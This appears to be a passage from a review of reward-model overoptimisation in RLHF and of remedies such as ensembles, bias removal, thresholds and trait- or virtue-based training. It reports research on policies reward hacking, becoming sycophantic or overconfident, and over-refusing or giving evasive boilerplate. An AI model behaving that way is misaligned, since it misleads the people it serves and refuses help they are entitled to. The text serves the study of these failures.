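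*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update the reward model without new human labels, which are expensive. The reward model also receives the policy's internal activations. After each training step, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, the one it scored highest and the one it scored lowest. The method raised win rates by 5.2–8.0% on a chat benchmark and by 6.3% on summaries. But if the reward model gives a bad answer the highest score, this update reinforces the mistake, whereas a new human label could correct it.

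### Ensembles

Several reward models may be harder to exploit than one. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, each with different random starting values for the final layer and a different order of examples. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies these three rules to three invented answers, subtracting half the variance in the third.

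| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Taking the mean ranks the answer that one model overrates above the good answer, while the two more cautious rules rank it below. None of the rules helps when all five models make the same mistake.

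In best-of-n tests, the cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The mean did overoptimise with these noisy labels. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty of 0.2 and gave clearly worse results. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were larger or had more data, so developers can combine these remedies. Ensembles of four or five models gave most of the benefit.

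Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and model size. These had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but their scores differed much more on optimised answers. When two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time.

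Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models reduced reward hacking more than ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, and both did better than single models. But some faults persisted with every ensemble. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for overall quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat assistants overused formulaic layouts.

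Averaging reward models reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. Suppose each model overrates an answer by a shared error of 1 plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to 0.45, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1, but the shared error stays at 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that, as an ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the one that is best for the ensemble's average reward, including any bias its members share.

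The difference between the two experiments probably comes from the labels. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the data and score the results, and the noise they added was random. Human preference data can contain consistent biases, such as a preference for agreement or length, and every member of an ensemble will tend to learn them.

### Removing a bias from the reward model

If developers can identify a shared bias, they can try to remove it from the reward model directly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) did this with five open reward models. To find the direction associated with length, they averaged a model's internal activations for long correct answers and subtracted the average for short correct answers. They then removed the part of every new activation that lay along this direction. For example, if an activation is (3, 4) and the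 length direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

The change reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and an answer's position in a list. Across the five models, the average size of the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on a general test of reward models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Some newer models had the opposite length bias, scoring short wrong answers above long correct ones, apparently because their developers had overcorrected.

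When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. This uncertainty bias matters for honesty because training a policy against these models could teach it to hide uncertainty. Removing the uncertainty direction reduced the bias in all five models.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues chose questions on which a reward model could identify the right answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to favour agreement with users who were right. Their preference for the writing styles of particular language models was also hard to remove with this method.

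The team tested the edited reward models by selecting the best of 64 answers, which moves a policy only 3.2 nats from its starting point, and did not train policies against them. Heavier optimisation might exploit what remains of a bias, or a different bias instead.

Another approach is to train the reward model to rely on fewer features. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) compute the score as a weighted sum of non-negative features, and training pushes most of the weights towards zero. On a test set where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

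The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against such a reward model. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers from before and after training. On average they preferred the new answer 51% of the time and the old one 31%, with the rest tied. This suggests training improved the answers, but the sample is small, and the comparison doesn't show whether a standard reward model would have done worse.

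### Discounting unreliable updates

A developer can also keep the reward model but give less weight to its least reliable judgements. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) does this with a version of GRPO in which an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If the reward model gets the sign of the advantage wrong, training makes a bad answer more likely or a good one less likely.

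For each answer, they calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign:

Δ = |advantage| / distance between the answer's features and the group's average features

They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the assumed size of the reward model's error. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the feature distance is 2. An answer with an advantage of 0.5 has Δ = 0.25 and gets a weight of 0.6. An answer with an advantage of 0.1 has Δ = 0.05 and gets a weight of −1, so training makes it less likely even though the reward model rated it above average.

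On the summarisation task, the method raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 21.0% to 60.0%. Its final gold reward was higher than the ordinary run's peak, so it beat even perfectly timed early stopping. It had the highest win rate in five of six combinations of model and task. In the sixth, it reached 66.0%, while a rival method reached 78.3%. The method did not prevent the gold reward from collapsing when the KL penalty was very small.

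The gain from 21.0% to 60.0% may be partly due to a weak baseline. Ackermann and colleagues used the same task, gold model and policy size, and got 62.2% from GRPO with a carefully tuned KL penalty. This shows how much a reported improvement can depend on how well the baseline was tuned, but it doesn't show that the new method is worse, because other settings may have differed between the two projects.

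### Deciding when to stop without a gold reward

Many of these experiments used information that a developer normally lacks. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by win rate under the gold model. In their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues used the KL penalty that gave each method the best final performance. These results show what a remedy can achieve with well-chosen settings, but a developer has to choose those settings using an imperfect substitute for the gold reward.

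Bai and colleagues use a second reward model as a check, and its score can show when to stop optimising. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this check may understate reward hacking if both models were pretrained on the same data.

Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the trained policy with a larger reward model and with PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not been trained on the preference data. PaLM 2 compared each answer from the trained policy with one from the initial policy. Because judges can favour whichever answer comes first, the team presented each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority. A judge from a different model family is less likely to make the same errors as the training reward model, but it may still favour long or confident answers.

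The judge's score should also stay out of the training reward, or the check will have the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Even using a held-out judge to decide when to stop training is a mild form of optimisation, so a developer who compares hundreds of saved models from different runs may pick one that the judge scores too highly.

The training run can provide a warning of overoptimisation. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the policy's parameters, rose as the policy began to exploit its judge. Developers can monitor this norm without labels, but the team cautions that it could mislead if the reward model has broad regions of consistent error.

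Human checks are the most direct test, but small ones can miss a decline. With 400 comparisons for each of two saved models, a real fall in win rate from 60% to 55% could easily go unnoticed, because the standard error of the difference is 3.5 points. A developer could use an automated judge throughout training and reserve human comparisons for the few models near the point where the judge's scores appear to peak.

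Whoever checks the answers needs to judge each one as a whole. If a policy trained only for honesty fills its answers with needless caveats, a second honesty model may keep giving it higher scores, and so may people told to rate only honesty.

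## Combining several objectives

If rewarding one quality might damage others, a developer can reward several at once, usually by scoring each separately and adding up the scores. This often helps, but an answer that is very poor in one respect can still get the highest total.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a number, its weight, and adds the results. In the earlier example with simplicity x and accuracy y, where x² + y² can be at most 100, a reward for simplicity alone drove accuracy to zero. Rewarding x + y instead brings both to 7.1, which gives the highest possible true value, 14.1. The weights don't have to be exact. Doubling the weight on simplicity moves the optimum to a simplicity of 8.9 and an accuracy of 4.5, and the true value falls only to 13.4. But with nine times the weight on simplicity, accuracy drops to 1.1 and the true value to 11.0.

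The weights a developer assigns to objectives may not match how much each objective influences training, because training responds to differences between answers' scores. If the helpfulness scores of several answers have a standard deviation of 3 and their honesty scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, equal weights give helpfulness about six times as much influence.

The sum x + y works well because each quality gets harder to increase the more of it there is. It does worse when a compromise sacrifices a little of both qualities. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan and the policy has three possible replies.

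| Reply | Helpfulness | Honesty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Balanced | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Flattering | 10 | 2 | 6 |

If helpfulness has weight w and honesty has weight 1 − w, the blunt reply scores 10 − 8w and the flattering one 2 + 8w. For any w, at least one of them scores 6 or more, while the balanced reply always scores 5.5. No choice of weights therefore selects the balanced reply, and adjusting them only switches the policy between flattery and bluntness.

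Some experimental evidence supports this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. Giving relevance more weight made the answers shorter and lowered the other two scores, even though both still counted towards the total reward. Those scores came from the reward models used in training, so they don't show whether the answers got worse overall.

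### Thresholds

A developer can also set a minimum for one quality and maximise the other, instead of adding the scores. A minimum honesty score of 5 rules out the flattering reply, and the balanced reply is the most helpful of the rest. Honesty above 5 doesn't increase the reward, so training doesn't favour adding more caveats once a reply meets the minimum.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out the general form, in which the policy maximises a primary reward while keeping other rewards above fixed thresholds. Such methods usually apply the threshold to the policy's average, which gives weaker protection than applying it to each reply. A policy that flatters 62.5% of the time and is blunt otherwise has an average honesty of exactly 5 and an average helpfulness of 7, so it beats a policy that always gives the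 balanced reply.

The usual algorithm, Lagrangian relaxation, has the same weakness. It maximises

helpfulness + μ × (honesty − 5)

and adjusts μ during training. When average honesty is below 5, μ rises, and when it is above 5, μ falls. At every step the policy is therefore maximising a weighted sum, which never favours the balanced reply. In this example μ settles around 1, where the blunt and flattering replies both score 7 and the balanced one scores 6.

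Protecting honesty in every answer requires applying a threshold to each one, for example by setting the reward equal to helpfulness if the honesty score is at least 5 and to zero otherwise. But if all of a policy's answers to a prompt fall below the threshold, they all receive zero reward, and GRPO provides no training signal from that prompt. A developer might have to start with a lower threshold and raise it.

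Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used constraints to limit overoptimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* describes a version of their method with one reward model. In this version, experimenters first train policies without a KL penalty and plot the proxy reward against the gold reward to find the proxy score at which the gold reward peaks. They then train a new policy to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the initial policy. Moskovitz and colleagues' original experiments used several rewards, and they found that correlations between the rewards affect where these peaks lie, so a developer can't safely find each limit separately and then combine them. Finding the peaks also requires gold scores, which developers seldom have.

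A threshold protects only what its scorer measures. If the honesty scorer can't detect a confident invention, that invention passes.

Some conflicts between objectives disappear if each quality gets its own output. OpenAI's confessions do this for honesty about misconduct, which the model reports separately from its answer. Accuracy and tact can't be separated this way because both have to be in the answer itself.

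### Helpful or harmless

For the 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected one set of comparisons about helpfulness and another from conversations in which contractors tried to provoke harmful replies. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict because refusing to answer is harmless but unhelpful. Reward models trained on only one set did badly on the other, so the team trained on both.

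Mixing the data didn't remove the problem. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything slightly sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

A second Anthropic paper from the same year, *Constitutional AI*, tried to make models harmless without making them evasive. A language model replaced human labellers in comparing answers for harmlessness, using a list of written principles. People still compared answers for helpfulness. The trained models engaged more with difficult requests and explained their objections. But when the team trained them too long, some replies to harmful prompts became harsh, and others included boilerplate assuring users that they were valued. The team called this an instance of Goodhart's law,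 rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies, and made the training labels less extreme.

These reports of evasive and formulaic answers show that a policy trained on two broad qualities can still overoptimise one of them. They mostly describe examples, so we can't tell from them how quality changed with KL distance.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Developers often add a term to the reward after they discover a bias. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can shift optimisation onto another, which they call reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with GRPO for 600 steps against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. From each score they subtracted

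λ × number of tokens / 100

With λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens costs eight points. The team trained four policies at each of three penalty strengths.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

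The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at the highest penalty, accuracy on open trivia questions fell by 15 percentage points. A developer who checked only multiple-choice accuracy would have seen no harm. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the policy had been more confident in the correct one 72% of the time, and this fell to 65%. The changes at λ = 4 were too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

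Since the runs differed only in λ, they are good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. The reason is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues point out that hedging takes words and that reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, so a policy trained to be brief may drop its hedges first. They didn't test whether the reward model rewarded confidence in these runs.

This explanation also accounts for the overconfidence better than it accounts for the loss of accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but only four of those came from higher confidence. The other 15 came from lower accuracy, and dropping a hedge doesn't by itself make a right answer wrong. The result comes from one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the four runs at λ = 8 varied so much that the 95% interval for accuracy is 29% to 52%.

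The replacement bias may vary. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a policy with a similar length penalty still deteriorated late in training, apparently because it refused too readily. They also analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit users whom the community had judged to be at fault. Replies that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty might also favour sycophancy. In their own training runs, though, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

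### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal the shift

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, most of them written by other models. They check whether it still ranks good answers above bad ones and whether its scores still depend on length. These tests can't show how a policy will respond to the correction, because that depends on which qualities are correlated in the policy's own answers.

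A simplified version of Lamparth and colleagues' proof shows why. Let L be an answer's length and X any other quality, such as confidence. If rewards and qualities follow a joint normal distribution under the initial policy, the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β raises the average of X by Cov(X, reward)/β. Subtracting c × L from the reward therefore changes the average of X by a further

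−(c/β) × Cov(X, L)

where the covariance is taken over the initial policy's answers. If confident answers tend to be shorter, the covariance is negative and the penalty makes the policy more confident.

The table applies this to four initial policies with the same reward and penalty. Every quality has a standard deviation of 1, and c/β is 1.

| Policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with true quality | Change in confidence | Change in true quality |
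|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| B | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| C | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| D | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The correction succeeds for policy A. It also improves B's answers, but makes them more confident. For C, it replaces one bias with another and the answers get worse, while for D it removes length that was somewhat useful. All four cases share the same fixed test set, so every score calculated from it is the same too. Lamparth and colleagues prove that adding answers or measurements to the fixed set can't solve this, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it.

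In this simple case, a sample of the initial policy's answers would reveal the correlations. Real training can move a policy to answers where the correlations differ, so testing the policy after training is safer.

Tests that use only rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty. A correction can therefore appear to reduce a bias when it has only weakened the optimisation.

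The remedy is to optimise one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, using best-of-n or a short training run, and compare their answers. If the developer measures true quality and every other bias of concern, they can tell apart the four outcomes in the table. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two unrelated initial policies. Even then, the comparison can rule out new biases only among the qualities measured, and it needs a judge of true quality that doesn't share the reward model's faults.

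### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published corrections for length bias by using five reward models to select the best of 64 answers to each prompt. One method estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across all answers pooled, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this bias was larger than the original length bias. With two of the five reward models, the selected answers got worse.

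The other method, which Fein, Lamparth and others had proposed earlier in the year, removed a length direction from the reward model's activations. It improved the selected answers with four reward models and made them worse with the fifth.

The team also reviewed 30 papers that propose or test ways to reduce biases in preference training:

- For five, there was evidence that true quality fell in at least one setting. In two of these cases, the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests.
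- Twelve reported better answers from the optimised policy, but didn't measure enough other qualities to rule out a new bias.
- Thirteen didn't measure or isolate the effect on the policy's answers at all.

None of the 30 reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without introducing another, and none measured whether the optimised policy had become more confident. The other 25 corrections may still have worked. The standard is demanding, and many of the papers were meant to show only that answers improved overall.

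### Rewarding fifteen traits

OpenAI has tried rewarding a much wider range of qualities. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. Some of these traits should discourage the excesses of others. For example, "dense usefulness" means packing practical value into a short answer, which limits how many caveats the answer can include.

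A language model generated realistic conversations, each designed to test one trait in one of 12 domains, such as health, law or engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria. In one, a user preparing a blog post asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier is real. A good answer has to retract the claim clearly, avoid inventing new citations and offer only claims the user can check.

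These conversations made up 5% of the training data in a reinforcement learning run of about 200 steps, and ordinary data made up the rest. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average and the comparison model scored 0.406.

The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking and health advice. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, the model was significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three. Scores in science and coding didn't fall. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the trait-trained model solved 30.5% of the tasks and the comparison model 23.4%.

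Two further experiments tested whether the training carried over to subjects it had not covered. When the team used only trait conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. When the team instead left out health and science, health scores still improved.

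Another experiment kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This produced no significant gain on any of ten evaluations, whereas the trait rewards had improved seven. The gains therefore came from the specific criteria rather than from exposure to the conversations alone.

The trait-trained model improved partly by refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% across the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 tested the trained traits themselves. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and the two models scored almost the same on the evaluations of scheming and of deception in written reasoning.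 Refusals can't explain the whole improvement, but they may explain much of it on some tests.

The experiment is good evidence that a modest amount of training on many qualities can improve behaviour well beyond the training data, but it doesn't show what happens under much heavier optimisation. The trait conversations were a small part of a short run, and the team neither trained until true quality began to fall nor compared policies by KL distance. The criteria could still have flaws that a model would exploit only after more than 200 steps. The rise in everyday refusals is small, but it resembles the overcaution that Anthropic saw in 2022, and a longer run would show whether it keeps growing. Each conversation mainly tested one trait, so the experiment also gives little information about how to weigh 15 scores for the same answer.

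### Training for virtues

Another proposal is to train AI systems to have virtues, instead of treating good behaviour as a list of separate measures. *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), an online post, argues that developers should give systems virtues such as integrity and kindness, and experience in balancing them, rather than train them to follow fixed rules, obey users or pursue chosen outcomes. For example, a rule against lying permits misleading statements that are literally true, but someone with the virtue of honesty tries to make sure others understand correctly. The post also predicts that a virtuous system would be harder to corrupt, because a firm commitment to honesty makes it harder to rationalise a white lie.

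This would address oversharing and pedantry directly, because virtues in the ordinary sense already include judgement about when and how far to apply them.

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* makes a related philosophical argument that caring about honesty means promoting it honestly. On this view, honesty also governs how an agent acts, so it can't be reduced to a quantity for the agent to maximise. A policy that fabricated evidence to raise its honesty score would be dishonest even if the score went up.

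Training for virtues still needs a reward signal. Reinforcement learning rewards a judge's verdict on whether an answer was honest, and a policy can learn to satisfy the judge without being honest. Critics of the proposal add that people have often taken virtues too far, turning courage into recklessness or humility into display. In the discussion of *Aligning to Virtues*, one commenter objects that people agree on the names of virtues but disagree greatly on how to apply them. The judge would have to apply one interpretation, which could be wrong.

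The post *Aligning to Virtues* concedes that virtues give a system more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether training has succeeded. That is a serious drawback here, because the evidence of overoptimisation comes from comparing a score with an independent measure of quality.

Defenders can reply that a language model doesn't have to learn what honesty is from the reward. *iVAIS*, another online proposal, argues that models already have the ordinary concept, though often in a shallow form, and that training should deepen it rather than replace it with an artificial proxy. It compares such a model to a novice who has the concept of courage but confuses courage with rashness. If this is right, fairly little training might be enough, which would give the model less opportunity to exploit the judge.

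Training can also teach virtues without scoring answers. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) found that training on documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour worked better on new tests than training on demonstrations. Some of the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that stage still used rewards, so it could push the model towards whatever its scorers overrated.

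OpenAI's experiment is probably the closest test of the virtue proposal so far, since many of its 15 traits are virtues under other names. It offers some support for the claim that good traits resist corruption. When the team instructed the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. But to train truthfulness, the team had to write criteria for each conversation and score the answers against them. Such criteria can capture more judgement than a count of true statements, but they are still a proxy for truthfulness.
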